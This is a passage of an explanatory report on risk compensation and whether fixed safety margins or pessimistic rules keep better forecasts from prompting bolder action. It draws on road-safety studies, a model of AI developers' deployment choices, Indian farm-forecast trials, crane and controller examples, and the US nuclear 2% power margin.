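# Fixed safety margins and pessimism as guards against risk compensation

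## What is risk compensation, and why would better forecasts bring bolder actions?

Risk compensation means acting more boldly because an activity has become safer or better understood. The bolder actions offset some, all or more than all of the safety gain. Many writers call it the Peltzman effect, after the University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully. Researchers have since looked for it among cyclists, racing drivers and people wearing face masks, and some now ask whether it applies to AI developers.

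The same choice arises whenever someone learns to foresee harm more accurately. Suppose a captain believes the water over a sandbar is 14 metres deep and loads the ship until it draws 12 metres. The draught is the captain's boldness, meaning how far an action goes towards the point where it would cause harm. In other cases, boldness might be measured by speed, reactor power, lending or the autonomy of a machine. The remaining 2 metres are the safety margin, or buffer, the distance the captain deliberately keeps between the chosen action and the estimated point of harm. Because of waves and errors in the chart, the ship may still touch bottom, and once in many thousands of crossings it may break up and sink. Tail risk is the chance of such rare, very bad outcomes.

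Now the captain gets a better chart. If the captain keeps the draught at 12 metres, the ship will run aground less often. If the captain decides that a smaller error needs a smaller margin and loads to 13 metres, the ship carries more cargo and may run aground as often as before.

Engineers, bank regulators and AI researchers have devised rules meant to turn such gains into added safety rather than bolder actions. Some rules fix the safety margin so that it does not shrink when forecasts improve. Others lower an action's estimated value according to how uncertain the estimate is, which this report calls "pessimism", or limit the acceptable chance of disaster. All of these rules have drawbacks, and whether they are worthwhile depends first on how large risk compensation is and when it occurs.

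### How much of the gain people give back

Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher whose website is Science Serving Society, measures compensation by comparing the actual effect of a change with the improvement expected if road users behaved exactly as before. In one of his examples, engineers estimate that a new guardrail design cuts a driver's chance of dying on impact by 10%. If deaths in such crashes fall by the full 10%, there is no compensation. If they fall by 6%, compensation is partial, because changes in drivers' behavior have offset 40% of the expected gain. Compensation is full if deaths stay the same, and more than full if they rise.

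Risk homeostasis is a stronger claim than risk compensation, and a psychological one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) summarises the theory, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982. It holds that people have a fixed target level of risk and adjust their driving to stay at it. If he were right, seat belts and guardrails could not lower drivers' perceived risk for long, and only a change in the target would help. But people can compensate without a fixed target, as the captain above does simply by weighing the value of more cargo against the risk of shipwreck.

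*People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a 2023 study, distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis. It defines compensation as occurring when a behaviour that makes an unwanted event objectively less likely induces another that makes it more likely, whereas homeostasis concerns only the risk that people perceive. The study found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but that this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

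### The evidence from roads

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made a set of safety features compulsory in cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, they included a padded dashboard, dual brakes, a windshield that was harder to break through, a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash, and a seat belt for everyone in the car. In 1975 Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). On this account, drivers survived crashes more often, but they also crashed more, and more pedestrians and cyclists died, which fully offset the lives saved. Peltzman's monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, describes the change in behaviour more mildly, as "some increase in driver risk-taking".

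Critics challenged Peltzman's data. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that Peltzman had used trends in published death figures and economic variables, while other researchers had found that seat belts and the federal standards substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Peltzman accepted some of the later criticism, according to the economist Randall Kroszner in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*. Kroszner says that seat belts did save lives, but that more reckless driving and more deaths outside the car offset part of the benefit.

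Researchers have since struggled to find even that portion. Cohen and Einav reasoned that if belts make people drive carelessly, the extra deaths should appear among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts don't protect. They studied all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, when almost every state adopted a belt law, at different dates. As belt use rose, deaths inside cars fell, but deaths outside them showed no statistically significant change.

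They also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the 5,536 that the federal government expected. Risk compensation may explain the shortfall, but it could also arise because cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law, and a belt does less good for someone who would rarely have crashed anyway.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and newer statistical methods. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among occupants. Most estimates for people outside cars were close to zero. But when they weighted states by population, a move to stricter enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis, as Peltzman's theory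 predicts. These results suggest that compensation for seat belts is partial at most, and probably small.

The disagreement arises partly because people choose when to take precautions. Drivers buckle up when the road is dangerous, so a simple comparison makes seat belts look linked to more deaths. Cohen and Einav reproduced some of the earlier findings in favour of compensation and showed that they were no longer statistically significant once this was corrected for. Studies that compare the periods before and after a single law took effect also cannot separate the law's effect from that of publicity campaigns or new technology that arrived at the same time.

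Delay also makes risk compensation harder to detect. Drivers may take years to notice that cars have become safer, whether from advertising or from having fewer injured friends, and longer to change their habits. Speed limits may change even later. Until then deaths fall, so a study that ends early shows only the benefit. People may also become bolder in ways that nobody measured, or only one group may become bolder. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a 2023 study from Israel, surveys work on bicycle helmets in which one team found no effect on speed, while another found that men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on.

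Risk compensation may be stronger in other settings than the weak effect found in studies of seat belts. An old thought experiment replaces the seat belt with a metal spike on the steering wheel that points at the driver's chest. Drivers would almost certainly drive more carefully.

### A developer's choice between capability and survival

The economist Philip Trammell has worked out a small model of when compensation should be partial and when it should be worse than that. An AI laboratory decides how capable a system to deploy, C, after other people have done an amount S of safety work. The system either causes a catastrophe at once, which counts as zero for the lab, or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

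P = exp(−C/S),

so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If everyone survives, the lab's payoff is C + k. Here k is the value the lab places on life without the system, as compared with the catastrophe. (Trammell measures capability in units of the lab's own satisfaction, so one more unit of C always adds one to the payoff.) The lab picks C to make exp(−C/S) × (C + k) as large as possible.

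A small increase in capability raises the payoff at the proportional rate 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at the proportional rate 1/S. The lab does best where the two rates are equal, which gives C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the lab deploys nothing.

If k = 1 and safety work S doubles from 2 to 4, the lab raises capability C from 1 to 3, and survival drops from 61% to 47%. Survival would have risen to 78% if the lab had kept C at 1. Under the rule C + k = S, doubling S also doubles C + k. Since k is fixed, C must more than double, so capability grows faster than safety.

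The sign of k decides the outcome, as these worked cases show for a doubling of S from 2 to 4:

| Lab's situation | C chosen | Survival | Survival had C not moved | Share of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = −1 | 3, then 5 | 22%, then 29% | 47% | 75% |
| k = 0 | 2, then 4 | 37%, then 37% | 61% | 100% |
| k = 1 | 1, then 3 | 61%, then 47% | 78% | 178% |
| k = 1, C at most 1 | 1, then 1 | 61%, then 78% | 78% | 0% |

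A negative k means the lab thinks life without the system is worse than the catastrophe itself. Few people think that, so it is natural to assume k is positive. Without a limit on C, safety work backfires when k is positive.

With S at 4, moving to C = 3 is the better choice by the lab's own standards, because its expected payoff is about 1.89, compared with about 1.56 if it stays at C = 1. Trammell compares safety work to a cut in the price of capability. When S doubles, the lab can have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, so it chooses more capability. Whether it also chooses a higher chance of survival depends on its preferences. Someone who cares only about survival would want the lab to choose differently, and that conflict is the reason to consider rules.

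The result also holds if survival is 1 − C²/S instead of an exponential curve. When k is zero, the lab then settles at a two-thirds chance of survival, whatever S is. The result also holds when the lab is overconfident. A lab that believes its system is as safe as it would be if others had done twice as much safety work picks C = 2S − k. With k = 1, the same doubling of S then lowers its true chance of survival from 22% to 17%.

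The assumption that more capability is always worth having does matter. If C is capped at 1, as in the last row of the table, the lab already reaches the cap at S = 2. It can't gain any more by being bolder, so any further safety work goes entirely into raising the chance of survival. Over the whole range of S, survival follows a U-shaped curve. It is certain when S is at or below 1, because the lab deploys nothing, then falls to 61% at S = 2 before rising to 78% at S = 4 and 90% at S = 10.

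Trammell finds the same pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and few people would die in crashes. Once flying was safe enough to attract passengers, many accidents became possible, but later improvements made each flight much safer. Passengers would gain little from a recklessly fast flight, perhaps a slightly cheaper ticket. In stock-car racing, by contrast, a little more speed can decide who wins, and Trammell regards the evidence for strong compensation there as especially good. Compensation depends on how much bolder people would be if they were less afraid. Where they are already almost as bold as is useful to them, greater safety changes their behaviour very little. As Trammell admits, assuming a hard ceiling on useful boldness exaggerates this effect, and in a smoother version of the model some compensation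 always remains.

One reader replied that the model may not apply to AI, because compensation requires people to be holding back a good deal for the sake of safety, and the reader did not think AI developers were doing so. If a developer is already going at full speed, it has no caution left to relax, so safety work does only good. The reader added that much safety research helps developers reach a common view of the danger, which makes it less likely that the one who most underestimates it will press ahead alone.

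Trammell largely agreed about the systems of the time, but guessed that restraint would grow once a system promised enormous benefits together with large risks. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns how developers behave in a given year. A company that keeps a finished system off the market for fear of what it might do is far below its ceiling, and for that company a safety advance is a reason to release. (Racing between developers adds a pressure of its own, which a model with one lab leaves out.)

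### What farmers did with better forecasts

Safety work in Trammell's model makes a given action less dangerous. A forecast instead shows people where the danger lies without changing it, so it could make them bolder or more cautious. The best field evidence comes from Indian farmers, who must pay for seed, fertiliser and labour before they know how the monsoon will turn out.

*Forecasting Profitability* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2014) models a farmer who dislikes risk and has no insurance. The season will be good or bad, the forecast is correct with probability q, and money spent at planting earns the most in a good season. The farmer spends less than would maximise average profit, which is in effect a safety margin. When q rises, the farmer can match spending to the coming season, spending more before good rains and less before bad. The farmer also faces less remaining risk, and so can spend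 more on average. This second effect closely resembles risk compensation, but here it is welcome because the original caution reduced the farmer's average profit.

Rosenzweig and Udry tested the theory with observational data, comparing farmers' decisions over several years with the forecasts that the India Meteorological Department issues around the end of June. In six villages with records from 2005 to 2011, a forecast one percentage point higher went with 1.5% more spending at planting. Farmers responded to the forecast in the four villages in Maharashtra, where it had some accuracy (its correlation with actual rainfall was about 0.27). In the two villages in Andhra Pradesh, where the forecast had no predictive value, the response was less than a third as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a second data set of 2,219 farmers across India, responses were again stronger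 where forecasts were better, and they were weaker on irrigated land, which depends less on rain. The two economists calculated that accurate forecasts raise average profits and make them less variable.

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence, from a randomised trial with five farmers in each of 250 villages in the state of Telangana. The researchers randomly assigned villages to receive a forecast of the monsoon's arrival, an insurance product, or neither. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research about 40 days ahead, and for that region it had been right to within a week in each of the previous ten years. An early monsoon is good for crops, so that year's forecast of an average arrival date was good news for farmers who had expected a late monsoon and bad news for those who had expected an early one.

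Good news raised investment. The pessimistic third of farmers cultivated 21% more land than similar farmers who had no forecast, though this result was statistically borderline. They also spent 31% more in total and were 17 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop, and their overall investment was 0.31 standard deviations higher. Farmers who received bad news cultivated 22% less land, but the fall in their overall investment was too small to distinguish from chance. Farmers whose expectations matched the forecast made no changes.

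If forecasts made people bolder simply by making them more certain, the farmers whose expectations the forecast confirmed should have invested more, but they did not. Across all farmers, the effects on farm spending roughly cancelled out. The trial therefore supports the narrower claim that people act more boldly when a forecast they trust predicts better conditions than they had expected. A stronger case for the broader claim that better forecasts make people bolder would need a measure of how certain the confirmed farmers felt before and after the forecast.

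Insurance is more like a seat belt than a forecast is, because it softens a loss without predicting it. In the insurance villages, farmers who expected a good or average season invested more once they had cover, while those who expected a bad one did not change how much they invested.

Bolder action was on the whole the right response. Households in the forecast group ate 7% more food per person, and an index of their welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant gain. An earlier version of the paper, *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), concluded that forecasts had reduced farmers' exposure to risk by letting them fit their spending to the season. A rule that kept every farmer as cautious as before would have prevented much of this gain. *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* (Rosenzweig and Udry,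 2019) put the value of accurate forecasts across India in the tens of billions of rupees. Researchers are now looking to AI for such forecasts, and *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) evaluates how well six AI weather models predict the local date of the monsoon's onset.

But heavy floods struck Telangana in early July that season, and the forecast covered only the monsoon's arrival. Farmers who had received good news had invested more and planted more valuable crops, so Burlig and colleagues think the same flood may have cost them more. As a group, they showed no clear gain in profits. Among the 46% of all farmers who reported no flood losses, those with good news harvested 57% more than comparable farmers without a forecast, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Forecasters cite past accuracy to justify trust, and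 here the accuracy was real, but it did not cover the flood. The flood was unmodelled error, meaning error from causes that a forecaster leaves out and so does not report.

Some of the loss from a failed forecast falls on other people. In *Rainfall Forecasts, Weather and Wages over the Agricultural Production Cycle*, Rosenzweig and Udry studied village labourers, many of whom look for work elsewhere when they expect a poor season. A forecast of good rain keeps more of them at home, which on average puts labour where it is useful. When the rain fails, farmers need fewer harvest workers, but more people want the work, so wages fall further than they would have without a forecast.

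## How should a safety margin change when forecast error shrinks?

Suppose engineers estimate that a crane's cable will snap at a load of 100 tonnes. They report a standard deviation of 5 tonnes, meaning that the true breaking load usually lies within about 5 tonnes of the estimate. This standard deviation is the stated error, the uncertainty that forecasters report about their own forecast. The crane's owner accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance that a load will snap the cable.

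If errors are normally distributed, the true breaking load is more than 3.09 standard deviations below the estimate in one of every 1,000 cases. The owner therefore keeps a margin of 3.09 × 5 = 15.45 tonnes and lifts at most 84.55 tonnes. Then the engineers inspect the cable with a new scanner. Their estimate is still 100 tonnes, but the stated error halves to 2.5 tonnes.

With a scaled margin, the owner multiplies the stated error by a constant z, which is 3.09 for a stated risk of 0.1%. The margin falls to 7.73 tonnes and the crane lifts 92.27 tonnes, 9% more than before. The stated risk stays the same, so the owner and the customers get the whole benefit of the scanner, and the people working under the crane get none. Some fisheries managers set catch limits with this kind of formula.

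With a fixed margin, the owner keeps the 15.45 tonnes. Nuclear regulators long required a fixed margin of this kind for reactor power. The crane lifts no more than before, so all the benefit goes to the people under it. The margin is now 15.45 / 2.5 = 6.18 standard deviations wide, which lowers the risk to about 3 in 10 billion on the normal curve.

The owner can also take only half the reduction. The margin is then 11.59 tonnes, the load rises to 88.41 tonnes and the stated risk falls to about 2 in a million, so the customers and the workers share the benefit.

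If the stated error included all of the forecast's error, the scaled margin would be hard to fault, because it gives the owner the level of risk they chose. A risk of 3 in 10 billion is far lower than they asked for.

### Error that the forecaster leaves out

Now suppose that the steel varies in ways that neither the engineers nor their scanner can detect. This adds an unmodelled error with a standard deviation of 4 tonnes, which the scanner does nothing to reduce. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the real standard deviation was √(5² + 4²) = 6.40 tonnes before the scanner and is √(2.5² + 4²) = 4.72 tonnes after it. Dividing each margin by the real standard deviation gives the real risk:

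| Rule | Margin | Load | Stated risk | Margin in real standard deviations | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scanner | 15.45 | 84.55 | 0.1% | 15.45 / 6.40 = 2.41 | 0.8% |
| Scaled margin | 7.73 | 92.27 | 0.1% | 7.73 / 4.72 = 1.64 | 5.1% |
| Half the reduction | 11.59 | 88.41 | 2 in a million | 11.59 / 4.72 = 2.46 | 0.7% |
| Fixed margin | 15.45 | 84.55 | 3 in 10 billion | 15.45 / 4.72 = 3.28 | 0.05% |

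Scaling the margin to the better forecast has made the crane more than six times as dangerous, though the stated risk is unchanged. The old margin was meant to cover only the engineers' own error, but it also covered problems with the steel.

Scaling does no harm if the unmodelled error shrinks in the same proportion as the stated error. Call the stated error s and the unmodelled error u. A scaled margin of z × s is then worth

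z × s / √(s² + u²) = z / √(1 + (u/s)²)

real standard deviations, which depends only on the ratio of u to s. If the scanner had halved both errors, the real risk would have stayed at 0.8%. (That is still eight times what the owner accepted, but no worse than before.) If u stays at 4 while s falls to 1, the real risk under a scaled margin reaches 23%. As s approaches zero it approaches 50%, because the owner then loads the crane right up to the estimate.

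Taking half the reduction works well here only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If the unmodelled error, u, were 6 instead of 4, the same rule would raise the real risk from 2.4% to 3.7%. To keep the real risk steady, an owner could take 53% of the reduction if u were 4 but only 34% if it were 6, and by definition the engineers have not reported u.

### How honest are stated errors?

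In *Not Normal*, the physicist David Bailey (2016) tested the stated errors of 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities by comparing pairs of measurements of the same quantity. If stated errors were accurate and normally distributed, two measurements would differ by more than five times their combined stated error in about 6 of every 10 million comparisons. They differed by that much in 2% of comparisons in medicine, 3.3% in nuclear physics and 12% when different laboratories measured the same sample.

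Some of the causes were mistakes, and others were things nobody had considered. For the first five years of the LEP particle collider, no one knew that electric current leaking from nearby railway lines was disturbing its magnets. More data can make random error as small as a researcher likes, but it does not remove this kind of error.

Bailey's results cast doubt on the figure of 3 in 10 billion. The disagreements in nuclear physics closely fit a heavy-tailed curve, Student's t with two degrees of freedom. On that curve, the chance that the truth falls short by more than m stated errors is ½ × (1 − m/√(2 + m²)). For the crane's original margin, where m is 3.09, this gives 4.5%. Halving the error behind a fixed margin doubles m to 6.18 and cuts the risk to 1.3%, a worthwhile reduction but proportionally far smaller than on the normal curve.

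The same data offer some support for scaling. Stated errors in nuclear and particle physics have halved about every 15 years. Measurements made since 2000 still disagree, relative to their stated errors, about as often as the full set does, which suggests that hidden errors have shrunk roughly in proportion. But among measurements of nuclear lifetimes, the stated errors of the most precise ones were too small by nearly a factor of two, while those of the less precise ones were about right. The condition for harmless scaling may therefore hold across a field for decades and still fail for the unusually precise estimates that tempt owners to cut the margin.

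Forecasts by AI language models show a similar gap. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on forecasting 1,000 quantities, such as the size of that year's silver shortage, by giving ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer. The best model's ranges contained it 79.1% of the time and the worst model's 61.5%. If the best model's errors were normally distributed around zero, they would be about 1.3 times as large as its ranges implied, and a margin based on those ranges and designed to fail once in 1,000 forecasts would fail about nine times in 1,000.

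Newer models generally did better than older ones, so this gap may be closing. But a more accurate model does not necessarily estimate its own error well. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), larger models estimated health and labour statistics more accurately than smaller ones, but every model was overconfident, with 95% ranges that contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to replace the stated error with a measured one. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that language models' 99% confidence ranges contained the right answer only 65% of the time. They applied conformal prediction, a method that widens the ranges by an amount learned from past errors. This raised the share to 99%.

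The US National Hurricane Center already does something similar with the cone it draws on maps to show the probable track of a storm's centre. It sizes the cone so that two-thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years would fall inside. Because forecasts have improved, the Atlantic cone for 2026 is about 4 to 8% smaller than the one for 2025. The National Hurricane Center's *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026) describes a trial cone based on the 90th percentile of past errors. A higher percentile is equivalent to a larger z, so the trial cone uses some of the improvement in forecasts to increase reliability instead of reducing width.

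Measured errors reflect every cause that operated during the record, even those nobody understood, but not causes that have yet to appear or kinds of harm the record does not cover, such as the flood in Telangana.

### The price of a fixed margin

A fixed margin reduces output. The crane lifts 7.73 tonnes less each time than it would with a scaled margin, so a builder who uses it must pay for more lifts. Caution can also do harm, as it did for the Indian farmers who planted too little because they lacked a good forecast.

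Specialists in optimisation call this loss the price of robustness, after a 2004 paper of that name by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. A planner who assumes every uncertain quantity will take its worst value at once gets a very safe plan but gives up a lot of output. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the planner choose how many quantities may go wrong together, a number they write as Γ (gamma), and then find the best plan that still works for any combination of that size. When Γ is zero, the plan ignores uncertainty, and each increase makes the plan safer but reduces output. If the errors are independent, they rarely all occur at once, so a moderate Γ can give most of the protection for a small part of the lost output. This reasoning is weaker if a hidden cause pushes many quantities the wrong way together.

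Whether the fixed margin is worthwhile depends mostly on the unmodelled error. The margin reduces a single lift by 7.73 tonnes. If the stated error is the whole error, the owner avoids a 0.1% chance of a snapped cable, which is worthwhile only if a snapped cable is worse than losing about 7,700 tonnes of lifting. With the unmodelled error of 4, the owner avoids a chance of about 5%, and the threshold falls to about 150 tonnes. Two owners who agree about the value of cargo and of lives could still disagree about the margin because only one of them trusts the engineers' stated error.

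A safety margin also sacrifices little performance when the limit rarely restricts what people want to do. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) describes a controller that heats metal with a laser and must keep it below 800 kelvin. Using a learned model, the controller slightly exceeded the limit on all three paths tested, reaching 805.8 kelvin on one. The researchers then made it plan for a limit of 787 kelvin, a fixed margin of 13 kelvin. The overshoots stopped, though one path peaked at 799.5 kelvin, and average laser power changed by less than 0.5%. The original limit had restricted the controller only at brief temperature peaks, so the stricter limit lowered those peaks and changed little else.

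Philosophers of engineering have also defended fixed margins by arguing that some dangers have no usable probability. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) compared probabilistic risk assessment with safety factors, which are fixed multiples by which a structure's strength must exceed its expected load. They regard the two as complementary because probabilities help engineers set priorities and judge the effect of safety measures, while safety factors guard against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. This argument supports keeping some margin whatever the forecast, but it does not establish how large that margin should be.

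Even with a fixed margin, some of the safety gained from a better forecast can be lost. The simple models in building codes often err on the cautious side, and *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a research project at the Technical University of Munich, aims to reveal this "hidden safety" and find the best trade-off between safety and material. Suppose the crane's engineers had used such a model and estimated the cable's breaking load at 100 tonnes when it was really centred on 105. The true margin was then 20.45 tonnes and the real risk 0.07%, even with the unmodelled error of 4. A better model halves the stated error and also corrects the estimate to 105. The owner keeps the required margin of 15.45 tonnes and lifts 5 tonnes more, so the real risk falls only to 0.05%. Nearly all the benefit goes into the heavier load because the margin is measured from the estimate, which has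 risen.

### Controllers that learn

Engineers face the same choice when they build machines that improve their own forecasts. In model predictive control, a computer uses a model of the machine to predict the results of many possible actions over the next few moments. It carries out the first step of the best plan that respects the safety limits, then plans again. Because the model is imperfect, designers make the computer plan for a stricter limit than the real one, a practice called constraint tightening. A robust controller tightens the limit enough to cover the worst error within an assumed range. A chance-constrained controller tightens it enough to keep the probability of a breach below a set figure, as the crane's owner does.

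Most learning controllers are designed to loosen the limit again as data accumulate. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the controller may act only if its predicted safety value, minus a bound on the prediction error, still meets the limit. The researchers intended the bound to hold with 99.9% probability, and found that the controller's success rate depended on which bound they used. In *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026), the controller surrounds the predicted path with a "tube" intended to contain the true one. It re-estimates its model as it runs and uses the resulting error bounds to set how far it tightens the limits.

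In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a controller ran a system of three connected tanks. As the variance of its predictions fell, the region it treated as safe grew and its safety filter intervened less often. The guarantees of scaled margins like these are only as good as the assumptions behind the stated error. The paper recommends periodically checking how often the true value falls within the stated range, and tightening the constraints somewhat further to allow for effects the model leaves out.

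Other designers use observed errors in place of stated ones. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) sets a separate margin for each step of the forecast, based on how far earlier predictions had drifted by that step. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, have their controller compare each predicted movement with the real one and keep a running average of the gap, g. The margin is

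L × (c₁ × g + c₀),

where L reflects how quickly safety changes with position, and c₁ and c₀ depend on the machine and on how far ahead it plans. The term c₀ covers noise in the sensors and remains even if the predictions become perfect, so it acts as a floor. Yoon and Kim prove that the margin shrinks on average as the model improves.

In simulation, the new controller drove a vehicle whose motors responded more slowly than its model assumed. It reached its goal without hitting an obstacle in 94% of 50 trials, compared with 64% for a standard controller, but took about 7% longer. On a robot arm, the new controller raised the success rate from 56% to 96% and took only about a quarter as long. The extra caution helped here because the standard controller kept choosing plans that its faulty model overrated.

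These trials do not show whether a scaled margin beats a fixed one, because the standard controller had no comparable margin and the new controller differed from it in other ways. The proof also assumes that the model's errors do not grow while the machine carries out its plan. Yoon and Kim's practical version of the formula omits c₀, so the margin falls to zero whenever the observed error does.

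The clearest measurements of what can go wrong come from safe Bayesian optimisation, a way of tuning a machine by trying one setting at a time. The algorithm uses a statistical model to predict how well each setting will perform and to estimate the error in each prediction. Algorithms in the popular SafeOpt family choose safe settings by requiring that the predicted performance minus β times the estimated error stay above a minimum. Theory supplies formulas for β, but programmers usually replace them with a constant such as 2. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest that this is because the formulas give impractically large values or are difficult to compute.

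In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test problem with β set to 2, and it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. Some failures were expected, because β = 2 gives a margin of only two standard deviations and each run makes many choices. With a valid formula for β, there were no failures. But that formula requires an upper bound on the "norm" of the true performance curve, roughly a measure of how complicated the curve is. When the researchers supplied a bound of 2.5 although the true norm was 10, the algorithm broke the safety limit in 1,338 runs, when the formula should have kept failures to at most 1 in 100. Engineers have no reliable way to work out this bound in practice, and if they choose a very high one to be safe, the algorithm may find no new setting it is allowed to try.

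To judge safety, the team's alternative, LoSBO, replaces the model's stated error with two constants that an engineer sets beforehand: the largest possible measurement error, E, and the steepest rate at which performance can change between settings, L. Suppose a setting has just scored 10, the minimum allowed is 5, E is 1 and L is 2 per unit of distance. Performance at that setting is at least 9, so the algorithm may move up to (9 − 5)/2 = 2 units away. The learned model is still used to choose which safe setting to try next, but E and L stay fixed however small its stated error becomes. The safety guarantee is absolute, provided neither constant is set too low.

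### A floor under the assumed error

The crane's owner could adopt a compromise between the fixed and the scaled margin by setting a floor under the error. The margin is then z times the stated error or z times the floor, whichever is larger. With a floor of 4 tonnes, halving the stated error from 5 to 2.5 cuts the margin to 3.09 × 4 = 12.36 tonnes. The load rises to 87.64 tonnes and the real risk falls from 0.8% to 0.4%. The differences between the rules grow as the stated error continues to fall:

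| Stated error | Scaled margin | Half the reduction | Floor of 4 | Fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 2.5 | 5.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 23% | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.009% |
| Load when the stated error is 1 | 96.9 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 84.6 |

The percentages are real risks, with the unmodelled error still at 4. Until the stated error reaches the floor, the margin shrinks with it as usual and the real risk rises. Below the floor, the margin stays fixed, so further improvements in the forecast only reduce the risk. Under the rule that gives up half the reduction, the margin keeps shrinking, so the real risk eventually rises again.

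An owner who somehow knew the unmodelled error would do better to set the margin at z × √(s² + u²), which would keep the real risk at 0.1% whatever the stated error. The margin would be 19.79 tonnes before the scanner and 14.58 after it, so the original 15.45 tonnes was too small for the old forecast and is about right for the new one. With the scanner, the owner could add less than one tonne of load relative to the original margin, while a scaled margin would allow 7.73 more.

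A floor is a guess at the same unknown quantity, so a floor set too low gives weak protection. With a floor of 2 and a stated error of 1, the crane's real risk would be 6.7%. The owner can base the guess on experience by comparing earlier stated errors with the actual errors, as Bailey did for physics and medicine. With a new kind of machine, the owner has little experience to use, and has to set the floor higher and lift less to get the same protection.

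## What happened when better instruments made old safety margins look unnecessary?

For about 25 years, most US nuclear operators had to keep a fixed margin between the power their reactors ran at and the power their safety analyses assumed. In 2000 the regulator let them base that margin on the accuracy of their instruments. One of the new instruments then proved much less accurate than its makers had claimed.

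### The 2% power margin

A nuclear plant's licence limits how much heat its reactor may produce, in megawatts thermal (MWt). The operator must also show that emergency cooling would protect the fuel if a large pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water. From 1974, federal rules known as Appendix K required operators to assume in this analysis that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, no matter how accurately the plant measured its power. A reactor licensed for 1,500 MWt therefore needed emergency cooling that could cope with an accident at 1,530 MWt.

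Operators calculate a reactor's heat output from the flow and temperature of the water and steam around it. An important input is the flow of feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam. Most plants measured it with a venturi, a narrowed stretch of pipe in which the drop in pressure indicates the flow. By the late 1990s, manufacturers were offering ultrasonic meters, which send pulses of sound through the water, and promising a smaller error.

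The Comanche Peak plant in Texas installed one made by Caldon, and in 1999 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exempted the plant from the 2% requirement. Expecting more such requests, the NRC changed the rule for all plants the next year. An operator could now assume less than 102%, though never less than 100%, if it showed that the error in its power measurement justified the smaller margin. Operators could also keep the old margin.

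Engineers call an increase in licensed power an uprate. The new rule removed the main obstacle to uprates, though each one still needed a change to the plant's licence. In an example the NRC (2007) later gave, an operator that can measure power to within 0.5% need only assume 100.5% of licensed power in its analysis, so the licensed power can rise by 1.5% while the power assumed in the analysis stays about the same. This is a scaled margin, like the crane owner's. The industry calls such an increase a "measurement uncertainty recapture" uprate, or measurement uprate for short.

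### Why the regulator judged the change safe

Before the NRC relaxed the rule, it tried to find out why its predecessors had chosen 2%. *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) reports that the agency found no basis for the number in either the published explanation of the 1974 rule or the decision behind it.

The purpose of the margin was also unclear. The old text required operators to assume the extra power "to allow for such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that the margin covered other uncertainties too. But a staff proposal from April 1973 mentioned only instrumentation error, and the NRC could not establish when or why the wording changed. A witness for the reactor maker Babcock & Wilcox linked the extra power to a manoeuvre the reactor was designed to perform. The NRC concluded that the margin covered only errors in measuring power.

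That conclusion rests largely on a draft that regulators reworded before adopting it. The NRC did ask the public whether the margin should cover any other uncertainty. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, and Caldon, which sold the meters, named none. Four utilities also commented, and all six respondents supported the change.

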